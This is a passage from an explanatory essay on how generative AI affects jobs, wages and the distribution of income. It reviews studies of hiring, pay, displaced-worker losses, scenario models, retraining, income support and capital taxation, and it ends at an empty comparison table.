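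Unemployment among these graduates did not rise significantly compared with the previous four summers, or compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu also counted people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one. This raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

Young people can lose access to exposed jobs without becoming unemployed. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a store, and the survey then counts her as employed. The payroll data suggest that something like this happened. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in late 2022, so losing 11% of those jobs would have reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of this loss, and the total fell by only 1.9%. Graduates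 are still worse off if they earn less or learn less in the replacement jobs.

The comparison years also affect the result. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. A slow rise since 2023 would not show up as a sudden increase in summer 2026, because the earlier summers already include part of it. The survey also includes few recent graduates each month, so it could miss a moderate change. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the graduate job market, but weaker evidence that AI has had no effect.

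Unemployment has not risen faster in exposed occupations overall. Since 2022 it has increased by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. However, an occupation's unemployment rate usually counts people who used to work in it, so it mostly misses people who have never managed to enter it.

### France and Denmark

In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues also report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year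 for people aged 21 to 29.

Hiring has fallen, but fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily isn't clearly different from that at other firms. Hiring can fall without changing the number of jobs if departures fall by the same amount. If a firm goes from 100 hires and 100 departures a year to 75 of each, its staff stays the same size, but there are 25 fewer openings for outsiders.

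The French figures do not separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. According to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), junior hires in office jobs fell by 28%, and the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. The same pattern would also appear if firms found it harder to train beginners who work from home, so it does not establish the headline's claim that AI is replacing remote workers first. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to remote work.

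A better way to isolate AI's effect is to look at which workers use it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared people who used AI chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the chatbots arrived.

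Chatbots had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. Chatbots may not have caused this faster growth, because ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

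Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark as well, but it fell no more at firms that encouraged chatbot use than at other firms. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the decline. It is not conclusive, because AI at one firm can affect hiring at another. A translation agency that uses no AI may stop hiring because its clients now translate documents themselves, and a cautious employer may delay hiring until it knows what AI can do. The two groups of firms also overlapped in their use of AI, since about 40% of workers at firms with no chatbot policy or tools had used a chatbot at work anyway.

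In the United States, firms that bought AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, according to a study that SIEPR cites. But successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, so AI may not have caused the growth. The Danish study handles this problem better by comparing trends before and after chatbots arrived, although its data end in 2024, well before AI agents could do hours of office work without help.

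### Pay in exposed jobs

Employers may respond to AI by paying less instead of employing fewer people. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a report from the asset manager Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared official wage data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed an occupation as highly exposed if Anthropic's records showed Claude doing at least half of its tasks. They estimate that after 2023, real wages in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the others. Their formula measures the level of wages, so this is a single gap of about 6.5%, not one that grows by that much every year.

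Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* reports that only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. It also reports that low-paid workers lost most, with a gap of 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and no statistically significant gap in the highest-paid quarter. Dividing 11 occupations into four groups leaves very few in each, so these differences are much less reliable than the overall result.

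Axios points out that the data center boom could explain part of the gap. Building data centers requires electricians and construction workers, whose jobs have little exposure to AI. If demand for data centers raised electricians' pay by 8% while programmers' pay rose by 2%, the comparison would show a 6-point gap even if AI had not affected programmers' pay. But few of the roughly 310 comparison occupations help build data centers, so the boom is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

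A second study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026), avoids most of this problem by comparing occupations within the same office-based industry, such as finance, information or professional services, and adjusting for remote work. By 2025, wages in an occupation more exposed to AI than 90% of the others had fallen by 4.9% relative to wages in one more exposed than only 10%. Advertised wages had fallen by 8.7% by 2026, and starting wages by 10.8%. A larger effect on new jobs is plausible, because employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff.

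The starting wages are less certain than the other figures because they are partly estimates by Revelio, a company that collects online résumés and job advertisements. But Azar and colleagues found a likely reason for weaker pay. The yearly rate at which people in highly exposed jobs moved directly to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points, or more than a quarter. Workers usually get raises by taking a better offer or threatening to. If fewer firms are hiring, an employer can pay less without losing staff.

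The payroll study found little difference in base pay between exposed and other jobs. Starting pay for young workers had no clear relationship with exposure, which conflicts with Azar and colleagues' finding on starting wages. But among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, which agrees with Azar and colleagues' wider result. ADP's figures are actual salaries, which are clearly better than estimates, but they leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

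Neither wage study finds a significant fall in total employment, but this is weak evidence about young workers, who make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample. Apollo's result is also weak evidence about exposed workers in general, because Edlich and Slok's estimate is so imprecise that employment in the 11 occupations could have fallen by about 21% or risen by about 11%. Their conclusion that firms have lowered pay "rather than" cutting jobs is therefore stronger than the data support.

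Both wage studies also rely mainly on a single score for how much of a job AI can do, regardless of whether it replaces or helps the worker. Autor and Thompson's results suggest that this score groups jobs where AI raises pay with jobs where it lowers pay. An average fall of 5% could therefore include much larger losses for people whose expert tasks AI has taken over, and gains for people who have handed it only their routine work.

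### The US job market in November 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, as Rainey reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the totals for September and October. The losses were largest in leisure and hospitality (31,000), transportation and warehousing (13,000) and government (12,000). Chatbots can't serve meals or move boxes, so AI is unlikely to explain most of these losses. Investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

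Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The economist Heather Long calls the market "low hire, low fire." In such a market, people who already have jobs are fairly safe, but those looking for their first one have few openings, with or without AI.

Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker's real wage fell. Wage growth was the lowest in more than five years, according to Long. This decline covers the whole economy, including jobs that AI hardly affects. The wage studies measure only differences between jobs. If their estimates are right and the gap has persisted, pay in jobs exposed to AI has fallen relative to pay in other jobs, which is itself not keeping up with prices.

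## How the speed of change affects displaced workers

US employers have so far adjusted to AI mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by laying people off. They can avoid layoffs this way only while demand for a kind of work falls slowly. Suppose 1,000 people work as translators, and 30 of them retire or leave the trade each year. If the amount of work halves over 17 years, employers can cut 500 jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If it halves in three years, only 90 people leave in that time, and employers lay off the other 410.

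Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers over ten years, the Miami Herald reports. Its economist Joseph Briggs calculates that a 5% rise in job creation would absorb them, because the United States already creates about 30 million jobs a year and loses 29 million. But if the 15 million lost their jobs within three years, job creation would have to rise by about 17%.

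Displaced workers must be able to do the new jobs, and many of their skills are worth little outside their old occupation. Finding work takes time, especially when many people with the same skills are looking. Employers are reluctant to cut the pay of existing staff, so when demand falls they lay some off instead. New jobs also need workplaces and equipment, which take time to build.

### Engels' pause

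In Britain's Industrial Revolution, workers waited decades for a full share of the gains. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Real wages didn't grow between 1800 and 1830, so some people spent most of their working lives without the gains that later went to their children.

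Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed more capital than Britain had, so the owners of capital earned more from it. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the middle of the 19th, and profits' share of national income doubled to more than 40%. Owners reinvested part of these profits, and around the middle of the century Britain had enough capital for the technology. Wages then began to rise along with output. Korinek and Suh model the same race between automation and capital for AI.

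Other historians blame the pause in wage growth on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Gregory Clark doubts that the pause happened, because he estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, but he calculates profits by subtracting wages and rents from output, so if his wage estimates are too low, his profit estimates are too high. Business records from cotton and wool firms give some independent support for his profit rates, but cover only those two industries.

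### What displaced workers lose

Even when the average wage recovers, the earnings of people who lost their jobs may not. In *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used tax records to follow Pennsylvania workers who had been with the same employer for at least six years. The displaced workers among them left between 1980 and 1986, when their firms had shrunk by 30% or more. Five years later, their yearly loss was still about 25% of their earlier earnings.

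Most of this loss is earnings growth that the displaced workers missed. Those who left their jobs in late 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars. By 1986 they earned $19,759, about $2,100 less. Over the same period, the earnings of people who kept their jobs rose by about $3,100, so displacement cost the workers who left about $5,200 in 1986. It had cost them $6,300 in 1982, so they recovered only about a sixth of the loss in four years.

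These long-serving workers were only about 18% of all displaced workers, and others probably lost less. But Jacobson and colleagues excluded the quarter of displaced workers who never reappeared in the state's earnings records, because they couldn't tell who was unemployed and who had moved away. Counting them as earning nothing would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

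Even people who found new jobs in the same industry lost a lot of income, which suggests that much of their pay had depended on their old employer. They may have known its equipment well or belonged to a strong union. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found a smaller role for employers in Washington State after the 2008 financial crisis. Hourly pay fell sharply and recovered slowly, but losing a better-paying employer explained only 17% of workers' losses.

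*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technology, based on changes in the skills required in online job advertisements. When an occupation starts to require new skills, displaced workers who lack them move to lower-paid work where their old skills are still useful.

A Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans also found larger losses for workers displaced by technology. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less over the next decade than those of people who never lost a job, about twice the gap for other displaced workers. Workers who lost jobs to technology during a recession had a harder time finding work and were more likely to stop looking.

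Young, urban and college-educated workers displaced by technology lost about half as much as other displaced workers, because they changed occupations more easily and moved into more analytical work. This is weak reassurance about AI, which now does much of that work. The study also covers people who lost a job, while the recent payroll data mainly reflect young people whom employers never hired.

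### A model of the years to 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) combines all these obstacles in one model of the US economy. Anthropic's economics team built the model, so the people estimating AI's effects work for or with a company that sells AI.

The model has two groups of workers. About 62% are in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. The rest do work such as construction, cooking and driving, which AI doesn't affect directly in the model. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios and give no probabilities for them. The main assumptions for 2030 are:

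| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

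The third row is the product of the first two. In the modest scenario, that product is 4%, close to the 4.6% Acemoglu assumed. All three scenarios start from the same estimate, that people used AI for about 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, and nearly all the differences between them appear after 2027.

As AI takes over cognitive tasks, employers first stop replacing people who leave and then lay others off. The unemployed look for work in both cognitive and other occupations, but a programmer who applies for an electrician's job is at a disadvantage. In US data for 2010–2019, 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues infer from such moves that searching for work in the other group of occupations is about 17% as effective as it is for people who already belong to that group.

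They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, where a month counts for little more than a day. Managers and professionals change groups less often than sales and office workers do, and in these scenarios many people would be looking at once for jobs that employers had not yet created. The results for the start of 2030 are:

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
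|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Pay in cognitive work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other work, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

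Pay for non-cognitive work rises because AI increases demand for that work faster than people can move into it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, gives the example of construction. If AI makes designs and permits quicker to produce, firms start more building projects and compete for the same builders. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI, but so many people are out of work that total labor income is only 0.5% higher.

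When pay adjusts more slowly, workers who keep their jobs earn more, but more people lose theirs. The main version of the model assumes that pay for cognitive work moves halfway each year to the level at which everyone would have work. In the extreme scenario, if pay adjusted immediately, it would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If moving halfway took seven years, pay would be 3% higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed.

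The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. In the extreme scenario, AI raises the average wage by 9.7%. If the supply of capital were much less responsive, AI would lower the wage by 9.2%. If investors could add any amount of capital without raising its cost, AI would raise the wage by 30%. Allen's explanation of Engels' pause relies on the same mechanism. Korinek and colleagues assume a fairly responsive supply because AI mainly needs compute, which investors around the world finance and builders can add in a year or two. If they are right, a pause caused by AI could be much shorter than Britain's.

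### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out advances in robotics, which could automate the physical jobs that displaced office workers move into. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* points out that the model also omits recessions and the effect of displaced workers spending less. It doesn't include possible political responses either, such as governments supporting displaced workers or voters blocking data centers.

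Another omission makes the model understate by a wide margin what losing a job costs. In the model, a programmer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, which in the extreme scenario is about 50% more than cognitive work pays. The Pennsylvania workers' experience was nothing like this. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how many people might lose their jobs than how much each would lose.

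According to Anthropic, the economists who reviewed the model disagree about its scenarios. Some doubt that exposed occupations will shrink at all, and some consider the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others think the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data.

Rapid growth in what AI can do is easy to believe, given how quickly OpenAI's agents improved during 2026. But the extreme scenario also requires businesses to go from using AI for 10% of the work it can affect to using it for 60% in three and a half years, which is harder to believe when most of them are still struggling to reorganize their work around it.

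### Retraining

Retraining directly addresses the problem Braxton and Taska identify, that workers lack the skills employers now want. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, compares people who took government-funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only help with their job search. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and by $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of this improvement came from moving into less exposed occupations.

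The Goldman study found a much smaller benefit. Displaced workers who took vocational or technical courses had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the next decade. For someone who had earned $50,000, that is about $1,000 a year by the end of the decade, compared with the $12,000 a year that Hyman and colleagues estimate. The two studies cover different people and periods. Neither assigned training at random, so the people who chose to retrain may have been more determined or had better prospects, which would make training look more effective than it is.

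In a policy framework for AI's effects on work, Anthropic (2026) calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed but cites better results from short programs connected to particular employers and industries. Such programs may be hard to expand quickly because they depend on employers with jobs to fill.

The number of displaced workers could limit how much any retraining helps. Hyman and colleagues' data cover 1.9 million periods of training over thirteen years. In the extreme scenario, cognitive occupations lose roughly 20 million workers, more than a fifth of their total, in three and a half years. If many of them trained for the same less exposed occupations, they would compete for the same jobs, and each would probably gain less than past trainees did.

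### Wage insurance and income support

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference in pay when they take a lower-paid job. For example, if someone who earned $60,000 accepts a job at $40,000, a program that covers half the loss pays $10,000 a year for a limited time. This makes it easier to accept a new job early instead of waiting for one that pays as much as the last. Anthropic cites a US study in which wage insurance increased employment enough to pay for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

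Even a successful program would cover only part of the loss, and the payments can end before the loss does. It doesn't help people who can't find any job, so it suits the substantial scenario better than the extreme one.

Unemployment insurance helps people while they look for work. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors relying on it because it already exists in every US state and can respond to many kinds of shock. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* notes that cash is also simpler to provide than training. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that very large job losses would also require other policies.

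Anthropic proposes extending benefits automatically when unemployment rises, so the unemployed don't have to wait for Congress to act. The evidence it cites from the Great Recession and the pandemic suggests that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work. It also proposes monthly payments for people who have used up their benefits or have searched for a first job without success. Ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover people who have never had a job.

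Support tied only to the unemployment rate can miss a sharp fall in pay. In the scenario model's extreme scenario, when pay adjusts immediately, pay for cognitive work ends up 42% lower than without AI, but overall unemployment is only 3.1%, lower than normal, so the support would never start. Anthropic recommends watching wages and labor force participation too, but unemployment remains its main trigger.

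### Slowing adoption

Governments could also slow the change. Anthropic says that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would support regulations and incentives to manage how quickly firms displace workers. The rules would have to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. But by then roughly ten million more people than normal would be out of work, and many of the job losses would already have happened.

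A milder option, which Anthropic would introduce earlier, is a tax credit for firms that adopt AI and move their workers into substantially different roles. Such credits can preserve jobs during a shock, but they can also attract fraud and keep unproductive firms in business.

Delaying AI is expensive if it is very productive. In the last year of the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15.4%, compared with 2% without AI. If the same changes happened a year later, GDP at the start of 2030 would be about 16% higher than without AI, rather than 32%. The lost output would exceed the pay that cognitive workers lose in that scenario, which is about 12% of GDP without AI. Compensating them in full would therefore cost less than the delay, but Korinek and colleagues note that transfers on this scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

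Starting the change a year later would lead to the same layoffs a year later, unless governments used the time to prepare. Spreading the change over more years would help more, because more people could retire, retrain or find new work before their jobs disappeared. But it would also delay the benefits for longer, including those outside the job market, such as faster cancer screening.

The case for slowing adoption is stronger where AI displaces many workers for a small gain. In one version of the model, AI is as capable, productive and widely used as in the substantial scenario, but 90% of its use replaces workers, no new human tasks appear, changing occupations is very hard, and capital is slow to grow. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but protecting the income of cognitive occupations would take 84% of that gain. Slowing this kind of adoption would cost society less and protect more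 people. But to target it, a regulator would need to know how much each use of AI saves and how many workers it displaces, and firms would have a reason to exaggerate the savings.

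## Who receives the gains

Governments that compensate displaced workers must get the money from someone else, most obviously from those who gained from the machines. The gains could go to the customers of firms that use AI, the workers those firms keep, or the owners of AI companies, chips, land and power plants.

### How a gain changes hands

In the earlier example, a law firm charged $100 to review a contract, and a machine cut the cost of reading it from $40 to $20. The table shows four extreme cases of where the $20 saving can go.

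| Situation | Who gets the $20 | How |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms, AI companies and chip owners all face strong competition | Clients | The price of a review falls to $80 |
| Clients can't easily change law firms | The firm's partners and staff | The price stays at $100 |
| Only one company sells the AI | The AI company | It charges just under $40 for the reading |
| Several companies sell the AI, but chips are scarce | Chip owners | Chip rents rise until the reading costs almost $40 |

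If the law firm keeps the saving, its partners and staff have to bargain over it. Few American workers are now in a strong position to bargain. Hiring is low, and *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the private-sector unionization rate below 7%.

In the second quarter of 2026, profits reached 15.2% of the value that US nonfinancial corporations added, close to the highest share since the Second World War. Morgan Stanley attributes the increase to higher prices rather than to AI making firms more productive. The figure is therefore evidence that firms can currently keep a gain as profit, whatever its source, but not that AI produced this gain.

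Over longer periods, income tends to go to whoever owns the scarcest input. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) points out that this was land before the Industrial Revolution, when population growth kept wages near subsistence. Machines then became plentiful and labor scarce, and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. If AI and robots make labor plentiful too, the inputs that stay scarce may be land, raw materials and perhaps energy.

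### How average income can rise while most households lose

Suppose ten households each earn $60,000 in wages, and their investments bring in a combined $400,000. Two of the households own 87% of the investments. According to Morgan Stanley, the top fifth of American earners own the same share of directly held stocks and mutual funds.

Automation now raises total income by 30%, but labor's share of it falls from 60% to 40%.

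| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Wages per household | $60,000 | $52,000 |
| Investment income of each of the eight poorer households | $6,500 | $12,675 |
| Total income of each of the eight | $66,500 | $64,675 |
| Total income of each of the two richer households | $234,000 | $391,300 |

Average income rises by $30,000, but eight of the ten households are worse off, even though their investment income nearly doubles. If those eight together owned 17% of the investments instead of 13%, they would roughly break even. If all ten households owned equal amounts, each would gain $30,000.

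Real ownership is less concentrated than in the example because many people own homes, but homes may not gain much value from automation. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel note that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. They expect company shares to gain far more value than cheap houses, because the houses play no part in making robots or computers.

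The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated income or wealth is, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is estimated at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022.

American household wealth rose by about $21 trillion between early 2024 and early 2026, and half of the increase came from directly held shares, which are concentrated among high earners. The top fifth of earners now own $49.8 trillion in shares, six times their yearly pay, while the bottom two-fifths own $1.7 trillion, slightly less than their yearly pay. Workers in the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly well paid, so many of them own shares that could make up for lower wages. Low-paid workers in exposed jobs usually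 lack this protection.

AI could increase inequality even if it makes pay more equal. Leigh cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. If pay follows productivity, the pay gap between beginners and experts will narrow. But Leigh also cites a model by Benjamin Moll and colleagues in which automation raises the return on wealth, and most of that return goes to households that are already rich.

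### Competition among models and scarcity of chips

The falling cost of AI, the spread of open-weight models and the large consumer surplus suggest that users will keep most of the gains. But AI companies could raise prices once they stop competing for market position.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that the high cost of training leaves a handful of companies dominating the market for leading models. Leigh notes that factories used to buy their own machines, whereas most businesses rent AI from outside suppliers. The owner of a machine can keep using it when the maker raises its prices, but a business that rents has to pay more or switch suppliers.

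Open-weight models protect customers from such increases only for work those models can do. A firm that needs translations can choose among many suppliers, but one that needs the newest model for difficult research has few alternatives.

Competition among models also doesn't increase the supply of chips, and even the older H100 chip has become more expensive to rent. AI companies can compete fiercely and still pass much of their customers' money to chip owners and makers, as in the last row of the first table. Users are therefore most likely to keep the gains from routine work, and least likely to keep those from work that needs the newest models and a lot of compute.

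### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Trammell and Patel consider what happens if machines eventually replace all labor. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. Suppose 100 machines earn their owners $10 each, or $1,000 in total. If owners build 100 more but there are too few workers to operate them, the return might fall to $4 per machine, or $800 in total. The owners as a group lose, and workers gain because their labor is scarcer relative to machines.

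If machines can operate themselves, the return might fall only to $8, which would raise the owners' total income to $1,600. More saving by the rich then increases their share of income instead of reducing it. Once nearly all income comes from capital, income becomes at least as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel think the US Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

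Inequality could then keep growing if the rich go on saving more and earning higher returns. Many fast-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. People who start with nothing would have no wages to save from, so inheritance would largely determine who is rich. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

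Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that labor's share of income falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must grow faster than labor income forever. Capital keeps growing only if each new machine earns enough to attract savers. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year as better hardware appears, a machine has to earn 33% a year. Albrecht thinks returns would probably fall below that level eventually, perhaps after capital's share of income has reached 70% or 80%.

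This is a good objection to the prediction that labor's share will reach zero, but it is weaker against the worry about inequality. In the ten-household example, a labor share of 40% was already low enough to make most households poorer.

Albrecht's objection to the tax is more serious. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. If the government takes half of the return, a machine must earn 8% before tax, so people build fewer machines. Workers then have less equipment and their wages fall, while savers still get their 4%. Workers therefore pay the whole tax, and even if the government gives them all the revenue, they end up slightly worse off because the economy is smaller.

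The objection to taxing capital depends on how much wages still matter and how quickly capital can adjust. If machines did all the work, there would be no wages to reduce, although less saving would still slow growth. A tax on machines that already exist also comes too late to stop people from building them. Hemel (2024) explains in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* that, in standard theory, the best capital tax is zero before anyone has saved and 100% after everyone has finished saving. Governments are always somewhere in between, Hemel argues, and a high tax on old capital makes people expect one on new capital.

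Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts the scenario. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to suppose that AI could dominate everything while property law stayed the same. He also expects people to invent new valuable work, as they did when farming needed fewer workers. This second point is a reason to doubt that full automation will happen, but it doesn't rebut Trammell and Patel's account of what would follow if it did.

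### When winners can compensate losers

In the ten-household example, a tax of only 2.8% on investment income, paid out equally to all ten households, would return the eight poorer households to their old income of $66,500. The two richer households would still have about $384,000 each, up from $234,000.

Anton Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have studied why people who lose from technological change may not be compensated. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, summarizes their conclusion that governments can potentially compensate losers within a country but have no effective way to do so when a whole country loses. Even within a country, the taxes that fund compensation usually lead people to work, save or invest less. The winners may also use their political power to block compensation.

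Korinek and Stiglitz argue that when compensation is costly, governments should also steer technology toward uses that raise the pay of the lowest earners. A tax on machines that replace labor could lead firms to choose machines that help workers, even if this reduces output somewhat. But Korinek told the Bank of England in *Transformative AI* (2026) that steering becomes less useful as labor becomes less important. If people do almost none of the work, helping them do it better adds little to their income.

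In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026), Jackson and Kanik model an economy in which AI replaces some workers, such as routine programmers, while others, such as machine-learning engineers, build it. As AI improves in the model, the builders' pay rises and the pay of the workers it replaces falls. Jackson and Kanik also calculate what taxes would leave all workers better off.

The table shows a simple case of the model with two groups of equal size, where only the builders build AI. Firms begin to use AI when its productivity reaches 1, and at that point everyone's pay is 100.

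| AI productivity | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of builders | Tax on builders that keeps the others at 100 | Tax that gives both groups equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

The tax that prevents losses rises at first and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the others' losses. With a productivity of 4, builders keep 150 after paying this tax, so they are still better off than before AI. The tax that shares the gains equally must keep rising, because the gap in pay keeps widening.

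These taxes have no economic cost in the model because everyone works the same amount whatever they earn. Real engineers might work less, retire earlier or move abroad, so the true tax rates would be higher. The model also has no owners of capital. Jackson and Kanik say that if building AI requires scarce chips, energy or land, the owners of those resources receive part of the gain and should be taxed too.

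If one company has a monopoly on AI, it charges more and sells less. This slows the fall in replaceable workers' pay but reduces total output. At first, the company's profits are too small to compensate the workers it displaces. In one simulation, a tax on those profits can fully compensate them only once AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. Until then, the government also has to tax the builders. Jackson and Kanik find that all workers can end up better off if the government restores competition and then redistributes, because competition raises total output.

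### Gains between countries

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they have had many workers who could become much more productive with imported equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this advantage. If factories needed no workers, companies would have no reason to build them where labor is cheap, so countries' incomes would depend mostly on how much capital they already had.

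Natural resources could help some countries, such as the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centers close to cheap energy. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

Countries that export services could lose income much sooner. Leigh warns that cheap machine expertise threatens the business model of India and the Philippines, where many people write software or answer calls for foreign clients. Suppose a country sells 100 million hours of customer support a year at $10 an hour, earning $1 billion to spend on imports. If AI can provide the same service for $4 an hour, clients will pay people no more than that. Even if every worker accepts the lower rate, the country earns only $400 million and can afford 60% fewer imports.

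The foreign clients save the $600 million that the exporting country loses. If the clients and workers were in one country, its government could tax the clients to compensate the workers, but no institution does this across borders. Economists call this loss a worsening of the exporter's terms of trade, the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports.

AI that helps the agents instead of replacing them could be better, but competition would limit the benefit. If an assistant lets every agent solve 15% more problems an hour, rival call centers can cut their price per problem by about 13% and still pay the same hourly wage. If they do, the clients get the gain. Exporters benefit only if lower prices attract enough new business, or if they have skills that their rivals lack.

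People in these countries also gain as users, for example from cheap medical advice or tutoring. Open-weight models let local firms offer such services without paying a foreign AI company, although they still pay for chips, which few countries make. For a country that owns little AI, the effect on total income depends on whether these gains exceed its lost exports and its payments to foreign owners. Inequality measures can be misleading here. Growiec and colleagues point out that when profits go abroad, inequality among residents may fall simply because fewer of the rich owners live there.

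### Comparing the remedies

Governments can change who receives the gains by taxing them, by paying people directly or by changing who owns the machines.

| Remedy | How it works | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
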